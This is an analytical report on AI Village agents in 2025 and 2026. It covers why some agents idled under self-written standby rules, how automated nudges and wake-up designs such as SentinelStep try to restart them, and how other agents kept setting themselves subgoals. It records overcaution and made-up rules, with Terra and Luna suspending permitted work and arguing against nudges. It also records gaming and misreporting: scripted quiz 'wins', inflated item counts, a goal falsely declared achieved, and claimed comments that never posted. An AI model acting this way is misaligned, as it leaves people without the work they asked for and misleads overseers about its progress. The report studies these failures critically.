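GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna both made waiting a standing rule between July and November 2026, in similar ways. Each had an open-ended goal and started on it quickly. When the early work got no response or no clear result, the agent settled on a narrower reading of the goal, under which more of the same work would be wrong. It then recorded a trigger condition in its notes, an event that had to happen before it would act again. Later sessions began with this rule in place, so the agent waited by default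 and needed a reason to act.

The notes that AI Digest reproduces show only the end of this process. The account of the earlier steps comes from AI-written summaries, which researchers could check against the older memory entries in the full dataset.

### Terra waits for better data

On its first day, Terra published a YouTube Short, a brief vertical video, on a new channel called Terra Contour. It also built an interactive map that bends around each click. In a worksheet it filled out before meeting the other agents, Terra described itself as an AI that likes "making the next step concrete". Self-descriptions are weak evidence of what an agent will do, but nothing in this one suggested that Terra would spend months on standby.

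According to AI Digest, Terra decided early on that uploading more videos without mature analytics would be "performative". It makes sense to check YouTube's figures on how many people watched each video, and for how long, before choosing what to make next. But one Short on a new channel produces hardly any data. The obvious way to get more was to upload more videos, which Terra had ruled out until it had more data.

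By November 5, Terra had written in its notes that fourteen kinds of ordinary work, including analytics, were suspended unless a qualifying trigger occurred. It had also forbidden itself to infer views from an interface, a report or another agent's claims. No amount of data could satisfy these rules, because Terra would not look up the figures it had once wanted, or draw conclusions from them if it saw them.

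Terra had also reworded its assigned goal in its notes, from maximizing views to "legitimate, sustainable views". "Legitimate" is harmless, since it rules out fake views, but "sustainable" is vague enough to justify putting off almost any video.

That day Terra was waiting for an "explicit EgoNight attribution correction". Going by the wording, this was about who had done or said something, not about the channel, so it would not have brought in any viewers even if it had arrived within the hour. Terra also noted that the Village's goal would end the next day at 5 PM, but added that this "does not override any boundaries below". Terra had therefore decided in advance to keep waiting despite the approaching deadline, which is one of the few things that might make an agent reconsider a long wait.

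Terra still did some work. It fixed a bug for keyboard users in one of its interactive studies, and in August it started notifying search engines of its pages. It also took a lot of care over a Terra Contour T-shirt that Gemini 3.5 Flash was producing. Terra rejected several mockups because of a duplicate compass rose, approved version 16, suspended its approval when visitor tracking appeared on the page, and restored it after Gemini explained. Terra could evidently be persistent when somebody gave it a specific task, but it had stopped starting new work to attract views.

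Terra also turned down most of what other agents proposed, though it agreed to half of the 22 requests that AI Digest counted. Refusing is not in itself a sign of idling, because an agent with its own goal has good reason to refuse distractions. Opus 5 agreed to 64% of 36 requests, according to AI Digest's *Claude Opus 5*, and it spent the same months disproving hundreds of mathematical conjectures. But some of the offers that Terra refused were link exchanges, which might have brought it visitors.

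### Luna waits for an invitation

Luna's goal was to build relationships with agents outside the Village, but it spent most of its first week on agents inside it. For example, it reviewed the opt-out wording in another agent's plan and checked a Chinese-language website for tracking code. According to AI Digest, it then got staff approval to post one public issue (a message on a software project's page) to each of six outside projects. It checked that all six had appeared, then stopped. Nobody replied, and Luna never followed up.

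Six unanswered messages are weak evidence about whether an approach works. If one such message in ten gets an answer, the chance that six in a row get none is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. Even if one in four gets an answer, the chance is about 18%. Luna could have written to other projects or tried a different kind of message. Instead, it decided to wait for a recent, explicit invitation addressed to Luna that named a specific piece of work, its scope and a condition for stopping.

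Each of these requirements is reasonable, but together they are very hard to meet. To use invented numbers, if an approach from outside had an even chance of meeting each of the six requirements, independently of the others, only one approach in 64 would qualify. An outsider would also need to know that Luna existed, and Luna had stopped introducing itself.

Some outsiders did approach Luna. When the ambassador of SimDemocracy, a simulated democracy on Reddit, asked about a Discord bot, Luna replied with eight questions, including who would keep the access token and how to take the bot down. It also declined to join a chatroom called AI Republic, because people could post there without proving who they were and the posts would stay up indefinitely. These concerns would be sensible for a security reviewer, but they made it harder for Luna to make its first outside contacts.

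Luna got furthest with Nervli, an artist who follows the Village. Nervli told Luna, through Claude Fable 5, that its web page "does nothing" when clicked and that its replies sounded like a test protocol. Luna apologized, drafted a prompt for a star-map picture and approved the art that Nervli made. This direct criticism got Luna to act after silence had led it to stop. But because Nervli is human, even this exchange didn't strictly count toward a goal about agents.

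### Why later sessions keep the rule

A rule stays in an agent's notes unless a later session decides to remove it, and a session that begins by intending to wait has little to prompt that decision. The reasoning behind the rule may be lost. Terra's original reason was the state of its analytics in July. A November session that read only the resulting ban couldn't tell whether that reason still applied.

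Text that an agent sees in every session can change its behaviour quickly. AI Digest's *Claude Fable 5.1* describes that agent's own study of the Village's logs, which found that one edit to the standing prompt raised the use of #-comments from 0% to 78% in three days. This is only modest evidence that an agent's own notes have the same effect, because staff control the standing prompt and the source is an AI-written summary of an AI-written paper.

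There is also evidence that notes often fail to produce the intended behaviour. According to AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.7*, the agent built a separate memory system after realizing that storing a rule in memory didn't ensure it would follow the rule. In November it admitted that it had diagnosed its habit of churning out content but had not changed the habit.

A rule to wait may be easier to keep than a rule to act. An agent can keep a rule to wait by doing almost anything that changes nothing, including opening a session called "Silent trigger-only standby" and closing it again. To follow a note to make one video a week, it has to come up with an idea, make the video and get through the upload page. If this is right, agents will follow notes to wait more reliably than notes to act, even when they give both equal weight.

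Terra and Luna weren't the only agents to end up this way. In its summary of the July-to-November goal, AI Digest says many agents were in "trigger-only standby" or fixed routines by the end, but it gives no count.

### Declaring the goal achieved

Gemini 3.1 Pro went on standby because it decided that it had already succeeded, not because it was waiting for an event. Its first goal was to gain Twitter followers, but on October 12 staff changed the goal to gaining followers on another site, delve.town. It was still posting on Twitter on November 3, when a staff member told it that its messages had become repetitive and that it seemed possibly distressed. According to AI Digest, she offered it a week off from posting and contacting people.

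Two days later, Gemini had turned the short break into a permanent ban in its notes. It still quoted her request to "refrain from Twitter posting or human outreach during this time", but directly below, it listed the Twitter campaign as terminated and its methods as "permanently suspended".

The request didn't mention delve.town, where Gemini's goal was to maximize its followers. But Gemini also recorded that goal as "successfully achieved, secured, and held against structural decay" with 63 followers, although a goal to maximize followers can't be completed by reaching any particular number. Gemini titled one session "Terminal standby; hold metrics", as if the current figure were something to protect.

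Gemini's decision was arguably reasonable, because the goal had only two days left and a member of staff had just told it to slow down. It was still able to work. AI Digest reports that after the request it wrote a 239-chapter treatise on the physics of computer hardware in a single morning. Little work was lost by resting for the two days after that. The same note would have prevented far more work in July, because an agent that treats its work as finished doesn't look for an event that would start it working again.

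### Holding for a leader

The Village's next goal, which began on November 11, put some agents in charge of others. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 led the project, and Gemini 4 Carbon was to settle disagreements between them. The agents had to take a census of the world's AI agents and show it on a live map that people could use. They needed proof that each agent they counted had been active since November 1, could use only legal methods, and could not review their own finds.

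Within days, several agents were waiting for instructions. Terra was in the same chat room as Luna, so the standstill there also applied to Terra and gave it a proper reason to wait from then on. Claude Opus 4.5 noted Astra's order to wait quietly for an assignment. It also noted that it must not merge changes into the project's official copy, because that was Claude Opus 4.8's job. On November 12 and 13, Opus 4.7 opened four sessions titled "Idle; watch for candidate display calls". By November 20, GPT-5.4's rule was to start no discovery, review or cleanup work unless Claude Fable 5.2 assigned it.

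Obeying such an order isn't low initiative, because an agent can only be expected to start work it is allowed to do. These orders probably also prevented wasted effort. The map's approval list identifies files by a digital fingerprint, according to GPT-5.4's notes, which AI Digest reproduces. Any edit changes a file's fingerprint, so an uninvited improvement could undo an approval and force somebody to repeat the review. AI Digest reports that Opus 4.5 pushed unrequested revisions during a round meant only for reading, and then apologized.

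Luna's caution was useful in this setting. It reviewed a batch of ten records, found that none had IDs matching whoever wrote the posts cited as evidence, and recommended against promoting the batch. Then it went back to standing by. Luna had spent weeks waiting for an invitation, but it did careful work when someone entitled to assign a task gave it a defined one.

A hold stops being a good reason to wait once the situation behind it has changed. Opus 4.5 was right not to merge anything on November 13. By November 24, however, Opus 5's notes listed it among the five agents allowed to merge, according to AI Digest. If Opus 4.5 had kept following its old note, it would have left its own job undone while believing that it was obeying orders. (Whether it updated the note in time isn't clear.)

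The leadership also changed on November 18, when a human announced that Fable 5.2 was now the sole lead and that everyone, including Astra, should follow it. GPT-5.4 recorded the announcement. AI Digest's *GPT-5.5* and AI Digest's *GPT-5* show that both agents' notes still named Astra as a joint lead two days later. An agent with outdated notes might wait for Astra's permission or obey a hold from Astra, even though Astra no longer had the authority to issue either.

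GPT-5 also had a wait of its own. On the afternoon of November 20, it opened five sessions in 40 minutes with the same title, "Win Dual‑Gate; publish TRIPLE_OK; start polling". The title refers to GPT-5's own procedure for logging in to Gmail, which has no obvious connection with the census. No lead seems to have caused this wait, so a change of leadership couldn't have ended it.

An agent can write down when a wait ends so that a later session knows when to stop waiting. Claude Fable 5.1 did this on November 24. Its plan, which AI Digest reproduces, was to wait silently for the lead until the Wednesday round opened or the lead redirected it. Opus 4.5 had no such end point noted beside Astra's order to wait quietly.

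Opus 5, working under the same lead, wrote the opposite default into its notes that same day: "DEFAULT IS ACTION". Its procedure was to look for unclaimed work, announce that it was taking it, and offer to drop it if someone else had already claimed it. It also reminded itself to reread the last ten or so chat events before claiming anything, because twice in a row a go-ahead had arrived while it was writing its notes. It still went on standby late in the day, after the lead announced there would be no new work that night.

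GPT-5.4 may still have been right to wait. Opus 5 was one of the agents allowed to merge, GPT-5.4 was a reviewer, and the lead may have given them different instructions. But if the lead had told everyone to claim unclaimed work, the reason for GPT-5.4's rule against starting any no longer applied, and its standby was idling. The chat transcript could show what the lead told each agent.

### Did consent and integrity require the wait?

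Neither Terra nor Luna accepted that it was idling. Luna said it was "enforcing the consent boundary" of its goal, and Terra refused to produce uploads merely to look active. If the AI-written summaries have the order right, both had these reasons before the Village's automated messages began to accuse them. Terra had decided early on that further uploads would be for show, and Luna had refused to follow up before most of its waiting.

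Rules and broken tools did close some options, but each agent had others.

| Agent | Closed | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Terra | Promotion to strangers without staff approval | Making and submitting another Short, improving its existing videos' titles and descriptions |
| Luna | Contacting people without approval, and publishing directly while its command line and GitHub access were broken | Messaging outside AIs, proposing new issues for approval, publishing through another agent |
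| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Twitter and human outreach from November 3 | Posting and replying to other members on delve.town |

Luna's argument about follow-ups is strong. Staff were still refusing outreach that autumn, so an agent that didn't follow up with six strangers who hadn't replied was behaving much as staff wanted. In late October they rejected two cold messages from DeepSeek-V3.2 as "unwelcome". On November 5 they refused an email to a researcher and advised contacting researchers only about larger issues and "at a much slower rate".

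Acting could also be worse than waiting. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the same goal as Luna, relationships with agents, but pursued it energetically and did much more harm than Luna did with its six unanswered issues. According to AI Digest, staff shut down one of DeepSeek's outreach campaigns midway. DeepSeek claimed to have left seven comments for software maintainers, but none had posted, and SimDemocracy's ambassador accused it of "salami slicing" its way into an informal judicial role.

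But Luna could respect the silence of six projects and still contact a seventh. It also didn't have to approach humans, because the approval rule exempts messages to AIs outside the Village. GPT-5.4 had earlier built an "embassy" for outside agents, which had live exchanges with at least a dozen of them over a protocol made for that purpose. An agent that answers on such a channel has more or less invited others to write, so Luna's requirement for a personal invitation was much stricter than consent required.

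Opus 4.5 found a better way to respect consent while still making contact. Muninn Alder, one of the people it wrote to, said they were replying only because Opus had volunteered that it was an AI working through a go-between. Alder knew this when deciding whether to answer, and could have ignored the message. Luna's approach protected outsiders from unwanted messages, but it also denied that choice to people who might have welcomed a message.

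The broken tools are a partial excuse. Luna's command line and GitHub access weren't working during the exchange with Nervli, which would have made it hard to fix a page that did nothing. But other agents passed on its messages and could have published a fix for it too. The tools are an even weaker excuse for Terra, which had uploaded Shorts before. YouTube is meant for humans and an upload may have needed approval, but AI Digest mentions no refusal in its account.

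Terra's appeal to integrity has some merit because the Village had plenty of filler. Opus 4.7, whose goal was to get people to play its puzzle game, concluded in November that its 886 short essays hadn't measurably brought in players. Terra was sensible to refuse to add to that sort of output, but its rule suspended all ordinary publishing, including videos that somebody might enjoy. Terra could have uploaded one honest Short a week for ten weeks and compared how they did, which would have produced the analytics it originally wanted without deceiving anyone.

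An agent can apply a strict standard of evidence without going on standby, as GPT-5.5 did with its daily puzzle. Its rule of "no churn without evidence" resembled Terra's objection to performative uploads. According to AI Digest, the result was a series of daily refreshes and repeated measurements of a tiny audience. The rule limited what GPT-5.5 would change, but it kept the site running and kept measuring even though, like Terra, it had too few users for the figures to guide it.

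The defence also fits poorly with what Terra and Luna did when other agents wrote about them. Luna wouldn't send a second message to a project that hadn't answered, but it repeatedly sent corrections about dozens of articles and summaries that mentioned its silences or how many automated messages it had received. Terra asked Fable 5.1 to remove it from a research dataset, and repeated the request almost daily. Their complaints about how others described them may have been fair, but both agents sent these messages unprompted, often as follow-ups, so neither was generally reluctant to start things or to contact others uninvited.

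## Automated nudges and other ways to restart an idle agent

Terra and Luna kept to their waiting rules for months, even though the Village's software repeatedly sent them alerts that they were idling. An automated nudge is the way to restart an agent that takes the least human effort, because nobody has to watch for it to stop. Nudges have worked at least once in the Village, but not on Terra or Luna. People sometimes had more success by asking for something specific. Other developers have worked on how to let an agent wait without wasting effort or getting stuck.

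### How the nudges work

AI Digest has published little about its nudges. Binksmith doesn't mention them in his FAQ, and the only account of why they exist seems to be Kozobarich's. She says the Village eventually needed them to remind idling agents, citing Claude Sonnet 4.5, which kept promising progress and then quitting early. Sonnet 4.5 joined on September 30, 2025, and agents at the June 2026 event were already getting nudges, so staff probably introduced the nudges between those dates. AI Digest's changelog may have the exact day.

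The rule for detecting idling isn't public either. At the June event, repeated pausing triggered the nudges. If the system only measured the time between actions, it would have flagged Terra only during its pauses, because Terra averaged more than two actions a minute. Under such a rule, an agent could avoid nudges by opening sessions and doing nothing useful in them.

*ai-dispatch 8.99.7*, an open-source program for running a team of AI agents, includes a simple detector of this kind. By default, it warns after three minutes of inactivity, nudges after five and escalates after ten. Its standard nudge is only a request for a status update, so an agent can comply by writing one and then go idle again.

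In the Village, the nudges seem to arrive as chat messages, since Luna addressed its replies to "@automated". AI Digest reports that from mid-August 2026 the system kept labelling Terra "[repeated-idling]". The wording suggests that the label follows a number of earlier nudges, but AI Digest doesn't say how many.

### How agents answered

Sonnet 4.5 went back to work only after several nudges, and restarting didn't always lead to progress. AI Digest's *Claude Sonnet 4.5* describes its habit of starting a computer session, doing almost nothing and stopping. It once spent eight sessions in a row failing to submit a finished answer file, and later fifteen. A nudge could have made it open another session, but wouldn't have shown it how to submit the file.

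Luna and Terra argued instead. Luna sent long, courteous explanations of why waiting was correct, in which it said it was "enforcing the consent boundary". Terra replied that it wouldn't make uploads or changes "merely to satisfy activity cadence". From mid-August, Terra filed near-identical objections. AI Digest counted dozens a day, though that count is doubtful.

The difference probably comes from what each agent already believed about its inactivity. Sonnet 4.5 had unfinished work and had said it would continue, so a reminder was enough. Terra had decided that acting just to look active was wrong, so a complaint about inactivity gave it another chance to apply that rule. The complaint also included no specific step for Terra to accept or reject.

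Some agents' notes rule out responding to a generic nudge. AI Digest's *GPT-5.1* reproduces a "strict activation rule" that GPT-5.1 had in November. It would leave idle mode only if a message named it and assigned it a concrete task within its remit. GPT-5.1 had some reason for this, because the census project had leads who handed out work. But a nudge that only points out idling assigns no task, so under this rule it could not restart GPT-5.1, even in a week when the agent was free to choose its own work.

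### Work that a nudge creates

A nudge can use up the time it was meant to save. The agent replies to it, and because the Village is shared and heavily documented, other agents may then write about the exchange. AI Digest reports that they published counts of Luna's nudges, a piece on its "80-minute silence mystery" and a claim that "Luna accounts for 59%". Luna asked for corrections and thanked the agents who made them. Terra asked DeepSeek, Claude Haiku, GPT-5.1 and Gemini to leave it out of their reports, thanked them and declared the matter closed. When some of them mentioned Terra again, it sent another request.

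None of this got Terra a viewer or Luna a relationship outside the Village. It also took up other agents' time, since they had to read the requests and edit their reports.

The requests could also distort any figures on idling that the agents publish, because Terra wanted to be left out of the denominators as well as the text. In a hypothetical week when 30 agents receive 100 nudges and one of them receives 59, the average is 3.3 nudges per agent. Leaving that agent out lowers the average to 1.4 and makes the Village look less than half as idle. Researchers would do better to count nudges in the original event log.

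Other systems limit repeated nudges in ways that the Village could copy. In *Prompt watchdog daemon keeps agents working*, agent.ceo says its software waits five minutes before the first nudge, 15 before the second and 45 before the third. If all three fail, it stops and notifies a person. The company offers no evidence that this gets agents working, but under this rule someone would have heard about Terra on the first day of its objections.

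Another method is to nudge only when something has changed. *The superlinear nudge* (2026) describes a system that reminded agents whenever they had unread messages. Some messages in shared rooms belonged to nobody and stayed unread forever, so the reminders fired on every cycle. The developer fixed this by recording the newest message that had already caused a reminder and sending another reminder only when a newer message arrived. This works for unread messages, but it wouldn't help much with Terra, because nothing new was happening to trigger a nudge.

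Nobody seems to have measured whether the Village's nudges work overall. Researchers could use the event log to measure how quickly agents resume after a nudge, but comparing them with agents that weren't nudged would be misleading, because the system nudges agents that are already stuck. AI Digest could test the nudges better by randomly withholding half of them and comparing how soon the agents in each group take a useful step.

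### Questions and requests from people

A person can ask an agent about its reasons for waiting, which an automated nudge doesn't do. When Adam Binksmith asked Luna whether its waiting was optimal, it conceded that not all its pauses were and promised more "reversible preparation", but it kept waiting. Terra conceded more when he asked about its standby. It agreed that standby should be "temporary and revisable, not an endpoint" and said it should act whenever it identified a specific, legitimate step with a positive expected value, but it also kept pausing.

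Both agents could keep their promises without doing much. Luna could prepare indefinitely without contacting anyone. Terra had promised to act on good opportunities it identified, but its November 5 notes suspended the research and discovery that might have found one. The agents may have been agreeable in the conversation without changing the rules they read in each later session.

Other messages to agents had more effect, though not all of them.

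| Date | Message | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Run the tests you have been documenting | Claude Opus 4 got through more than 50, while the others struggled with misclicks |
| September 2025 | Focus on the debates (sent repeatedly) | The agents went on documenting supposed software bugs |
| December 2025 | Pick an entirely new goal and note it in your memory | The agents started a variety of projects |
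| June 2026 | A reminder to Claude Opus 4.5 of its Substack goal | Opus 4.5 resumed work on the newsletter |

The reminder to Opus 4.5 is the clearest success. Its goal was to gain subscribers on Substack, and it admitted that it had "genuinely forgotten" this until Binksmith reminded it on June 12, according to AI Digest. It went on to produce about 69 posts and a stream of guest articles. (The date is puzzling, because the Village's long round of personal goals began on July 6. Either Opus 4.5 had the goal earlier or the AI-written summary has misdated the reminder.)

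But Opus 4.5 was already publishing text fragments by the hundred thousand, so the reminder redirected it rather than restarting it. Afterwards it still confused its goal, and in November it realized that it had been pursuing views instead of subscribers, which had hovered between about 1,880 and 2,000 and ended around 2,100. That same day, which the Village had set aside for reflection, it answered six people whose messages it had neglected. Terra's notes, by contrast, still listed its goal of getting views on YouTube, though in altered wording, so a reminder would have told it little new.

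The message about tests probably worked because the agents had already spent two weeks on the benchmark, and Opus 4 could start on the first test immediately. The December message asked the agents to change their notes, so the new goal would still be there in later sessions. If Binksmith had asked Terra to replace its standby rule with one video idea, he might have got more than a concession, but nobody seems to have tried this.

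A specific request isn't always enough. During the debate week, the agents ignored a clear alternative to their bug reports, and later found that 48% of the bugs couldn't be reproduced. In the November census, the project's two leads asked DeepSeek-V3.2 to stop posting "monitoring" updates. AI Digest's *DeepSeek News Wire* reports that it posted eight more after the second request. But it did useful work when given a bounded task, such as reviewing a batch of 40 rows. It may be easier for an agent to start a new task than to stop a habit with nothing to replace it.

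### Waking at a set time or on an event

Some waiting is necessary, and the harness can make it use little compute. A scheduled wake-up works like the pause tool that Village agents used to have. It suits a wait with a known end, such as Opus 4.6's wait for the next day's petrol price.

Waking an agent does not ensure that it will do useful work. *When Agent Loops Stop Moving* describes an agent whose developer gave it broad instructions to improve itself and act autonomously. A regular "heartbeat" woke it to check announcements and forum activity, build something, save the work and record what it had learned. At first, it added interesting features to its project. After a while, the heartbeat still woke it, but it checked how many replies and poll votes it had and then stalled, no longer choosing things to build.

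If an agent is waiting for someone to act, the software can wake it when that person does. *Build Long-running AI agents that pause, resume, and never lose context* (Saboo and Dong, 2026), a Google tutorial, sets up an agent that handles the paperwork, accounts and equipment a new employee needs before their first day. After sending the welcome packet, the agent records that it has done so and is waiting for signed documents. The server can then shut down for days. When the employee signs, the signing service sends a message to a web address, and the software loads the saved record, changes the current step to "documents signed" and only then calls the model. The prompt includes the model's next job, which is to have the employee's accounts set up.

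Saboo and Dong warn that an agent that resumes from a long chat history may "remember" approvals that nobody gave, and the explicit record also guards against this. In one of their tests, a user asks to skip the signature, and the agent passes only if it refuses and calls no tools. This is the right kind of waiting, because the developer has decided in advance what the agent is waiting for and what it will do next.

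This design fails if the event never comes. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote programs to watch for a web address that GPT-5 was supposed to post for a forecasting project, and boasted that they would respond within five seconds. GPT-5 never posted it. A time limit would have helped, such as an instruction for DeepSeek-V3.2 to ask GPT-5 after an hour and build its own tracker after two. Terra's wait for a correction had the same weakness.

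### SentinelStep

Often no outside service will send a signal, so the agent has to check for events itself, which is called polling. The hard part is deciding how often to check. If an event is equally likely at any moment, an agent that checks every five minutes makes 12 checks an hour and notices the event two and a half minutes late on average. Checking once an hour means 11 fewer checks but raises the average delay to half an hour.

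Microsoft's SentinelStep, a mechanism for monitoring tasks, first estimates how often to check based on the type of task, so an email inbox and a company's quarterly earnings get different intervals. It then adjusts the interval based on what it observes. On each check, an agent gathers the information, and a coordinating program determines whether the condition is met. If it is, the plan moves on to its next step. Otherwise, the program schedules the next check and restores the agent's saved state from after the first check, so the agent's context doesn't fill up with hundreds of records of checks where nothing happened.

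To test this, the researchers built artificial websites where they could schedule the event, because a real one, such as a software project reaching 10,000 stars on GitHub, happens only once. Their 28 test scenarios include incoming messages and changing flight availability. Agents did well with or without SentinelStep on tasks lasting 30 seconds or a minute, but the results differed on longer waits.

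| Length of task | Success without SentinelStep | Success with SentinelStep |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5.6% | 33.3% |
| 2 hours | 5.6% | 38.9% |

The improvement is large, but agents with SentinelStep still failed about two-thirds of the hour-long tasks. The test may also have been small. Microsoft doesn't give the number of runs in its post, but each percentage matches a result out of 18 runs, with one success without SentinelStep and six or seven with it. If so, the apparent rise in success from one hour to two is a difference of one run.

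SentinelStep would have suited GPT-5.4's repeated checks of its email and forms for news of its pictures. It could also have handled Terra's wait by checking once an hour for the EgoNight correction. Terra would then have made eight checks a day instead of taking around 1,100 actions, and would have published the same number of videos.

### Why waking an agent doesn't give it a subgoal

All of these designs return an agent to a next step that already exists. In the Google tutorial, the developer wrote that step, and in SentinelStep it is part of a plan that the user can edit. An agent with an open-ended goal often has no next step until it thinks of one. If the agent's notes suspend all ordinary work, waking it more often only makes it reread those notes more often.

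A staff member could attach an instruction to the timer, such as "make one Short every Monday." This would probably have helped Terra, but the staff member would have supplied the subgoal. An agent could also write its own schedule, as long as it was still willing to set itself work.

The harness could do somewhat more by making standby rules expire. It might remove any such rule after a week unless the agent wrote a new reason to keep it, and ask the agent for one permitted step it could take in the meantime. This would enforce Terra's own concession that standby should be temporary. Terra might still have renewed the rule every week, since it had never had trouble finding reasons to wait.

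## Agents that keep setting themselves new subgoals

Agents with initiative find their own next step by repeating a cycle. They compare the current situation with their goal, pick something that is missing, turn it into a subgoal they can act on now, act, and check the result. GPT-5.6 Terra got stuck at the check because it would not make more videos until it had more data. Several other agents kept the cycle going for months, though often with subgoals that brought them no closer to their goals.

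### Three pictures on walls

Between July and November 2026, GPT-5.4's goal was to maximize the number of pieces of its art hanging in people's houses. According to AI Digest, it set itself new subgoals several times.

| What GPT-5.4 found | Subgoal it set | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody had its art | Build Quiet Rooms, a website with free art to print | The site went up, but people had to find it |
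| Few people knew about the site | Send emails, post on Pinterest, ask for human helpers | Mostly blocked or unanswered for weeks |
| Critics called the work "too sterile" and a "wall of text" | Cut the text, warm up the colors, add options for people without a printer | A friendlier site, but no certain effect on placements |
| A commenter named Laura wanted bold, witchy symbols | Make a three-part picture for her kitchen | She printed it and called the spot permanent |

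Some of the outreach failed for reasons beyond GPT-5.4's control. Pinterest, for example, asked for a birthdate, which the agent refused to invent. But each failure or complaint gave it something specific to change. For the second placement, Katherine took a picture called *After Hours Window* to a store's photo counter and reported that she had framed and hung it. GPT-5.4 had added instructions for using a print shop, though AI Digest doesn't say whether she followed them. A third picture, *Blue Lotus Study*, was also placed permanently.

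GPT-5.4 checked its results strictly. It didn't count messages like "printing tonight", and it recorded other agents' opinions of its art separately from people's. One person planned to hang 12 pieces after moving house. Counting those would have raised GPT-5.4's total from 3 to 15 and given it less reason to change anything.

GPT-5.4's three placements are still few for the 742 hours the Village ran under that goal, about one per 250 hours. GPT-5.4 kept choosing new subgoals, and on many days it made dozens of tiny updates to the site, including edits to text that nobody had viewed. Its best subgoal came from Laura. According to AI Digest, GPT-5.4 succeeded only when a specific person wanted something specific.

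### When the subgoal is only a number

The hardest part of the cycle is choosing what to do next. An agent can avoid this choice by adopting a countable subgoal, because the next step is always to produce one more item. The check also becomes easy, because the count goes up whether or not anyone wants the items.

Claude Opus 4.5 repeatedly set itself new subgoals. It produced 845,000 text fragments, which began as poetry during a period when it could choose its own goal. AI Digest reports that it produced 300,000 of them in one day. The Village ran for about four hours a day at the time, so the rate was around 20 fragments a second. Opus 4.5 must have used a script and can't have considered each fragment separately.

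When given the goal of beating games, agents on Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models wrote scripts that ran up their counts of wins or completions. Opus 4.5 ran 57,000 "completions" of an arithmetic quiz in a day, until Binksmith explained that they counted for nothing. According to AI Digest, Gemini 3.1 Pro had won Hangman and Go Fish by hand before it discovered that it could script the same quiz and claimed thousands of wins. GPT-5.4 also ran thousands of automated games. After Binksmith called them unimpressive, it finished the text adventure *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* with the full 400 points.

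Gemini 3.1 Pro similarly produced a 239-chapter thesis on computer hardware. If it wrote the thesis in one morning, as claimed on its profile, it averaged more than a chapter a minute. Its goal was still to gain followers on delve.town, where it had only 63 after 501 posts.

Two agents with broader goals ended up doing the same thing. AI Digest's *GLM-5.2* describes an agent running on another Z.ai model with the goal of maximizing AI wellbeing in the world. It started with a website, a survey and a charter. By September it was turning research papers into numbered "patterns", one per paper, and publishing each in English and Chinese. Its total rose from about 10,000 patterns on October 3 to 40,000 on October 15, or roughly seven a minute during working hours, and finished at 81,364. Afterwards it judged that the first 200, which it had written slowly, were worth more than all the rest. It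 also said that the work should have been getting harder if it was asking real questions, and that the ease was a sign it wasn't.

Gemini 3.8 Flash's goal was to do as many jobs as possible for other agents. On its first afternoon it answered real requests, and AI Digest's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* describes it publishing news articles for agents whose command lines had failed. It then began checking other work, most of which nobody had asked it to check. It grouped these "jobs" into "Grand Waves" of twenty and announced progress every few minutes. Its final count was about 54,740. In a retrospective, it concluded that its counter no longer had any connection to what other agents could read or use.

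The agents kept most of these counts themselves. They sometimes checked each other's numbers, but this could make the problem worse. A check could confirm that pattern 50,000 existed without showing that anyone needed it. Gemini 3.1 Pro spent days recording Opus 4.5's fragment milestones, and Gemini 3.8 Flash certified GLM-5.2's.

Staff sometimes encouraged this. In April 2026, they asked each agent to build an interactive world and to "keep adding and expanding more and more for the entire week". AI Digest's *Build your own interactive world!* (2026) reports that Opus 4.5's garden grew from 165 hidden "secrets" to 600,000 in two days, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 built 70,000 places to visit. No visitor could have explored more than a tiny part of either. The summary concludes that once agents start expanding something, they tend to neglect its quality. That seems right, but these agents had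 also been told to keep expanding.

### What agents start when nobody assigns a goal

In some weeks the staff let agents choose their own goals. These weeks test initiative more directly, because an agent has to come up with the goal as well as the steps.

In October 2025, most agents quickly found something to do when asked to choose their own goals. AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025) describes Claude Sonnet 4.5 making six pieces of computer-generated art and o3 trying to build a bot that fetched NASA's astronomy picture of the day. The staff had banned documents, spreadsheets and bug reports, which had taken up much of the agents' time until then. Binksmith still had to ask the agents several times that week to stop waiting.

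Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro began the next free week, in December, by cataloguing supposed faults in their computers, in works such as an "Atlas of Friction". Binksmith told them that unexpected behaviour was nearly always their own mistake, and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed that carrying on would waste time. According to AI Digest, it then spent two and a half days trying to receive a single file. It tried email, shared links and command-line downloads before Gemini 3 Pro pasted the file into the chat in 24 pieces. Gemini 2.5 Pro could evidently keep finding new ways to pursue a subgoal, but it did not check whether the subgoal was still worth the time.

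Other agents got more done that week. DeepSeek-V3.2 built a live dashboard of the Village's activity, Opus 4.5 wrote to people about AI consciousness, and GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 worked through their email.

The kickoff message for the free week in February 2026 urged agents "not to sleep, wait, or monitor". Agents started so many projects that a shared handbook grew from seven sections to more than 45 in one day. AI Digest's *Pick your own goal* (2026) mentions no idling. This is weak evidence that the instruction helped, because the group also included newer models than it had in October.

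The best project that week was a history of the Village, led by Claude Opus 4.6. On February 19 and 20, its event log grew from 276 entries to 487. Agents divided up the periods to research and reserved blocks of entry numbers so they wouldn't overwrite each other's work. Checking the log gave them new subgoals. Some entries were dated January 2025, but the Village didn't open until that April. The agents compared entries with the transcripts, worked out a formula to convert the Village's day numbers into calendar dates, and declared every date accurate. A later check found 34 wrong dates, and another found 24 entries that the correction had missed.

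Judging by the log, a countable subgoal can work if each item fills a real gap and someone can check it against a source. Sonnet 4.6 wrote 52 essays that week about problems of working in groups of agents, and they met neither condition. The last essay tried to synthesize the others, although Sonnet 4.6 said it had not read most of them.

Most of the February projects were about the Village itself. Besides the handbook and the history, agents built an archive of their past work, a directory of their websites and a diagram of who had worked with whom. One essay from that week described this bias as a preference for text that is finite, legible and adds to an existing series. Such projects suit agents because they already have all the material and don't need any outsider's agreement. But the projects are less useful practice for a goal like GPT-5.4's, which depended on people the agent had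 never met.

### After the obvious tasks are done

In a review of 2025, Tekofsky says that agents become less effective after the most obvious tasks, and that newer agents stay on task for longer. She gives no figures, but several agents from 2026 show the same drop in effectiveness. This is probably because an agent can get the first few subgoals from general knowledge, such as that a shop needs products and a video channel needs videos. Later steps depend on why these particular visitors aren't buying or watching, which an agent can learn only from results or from people.

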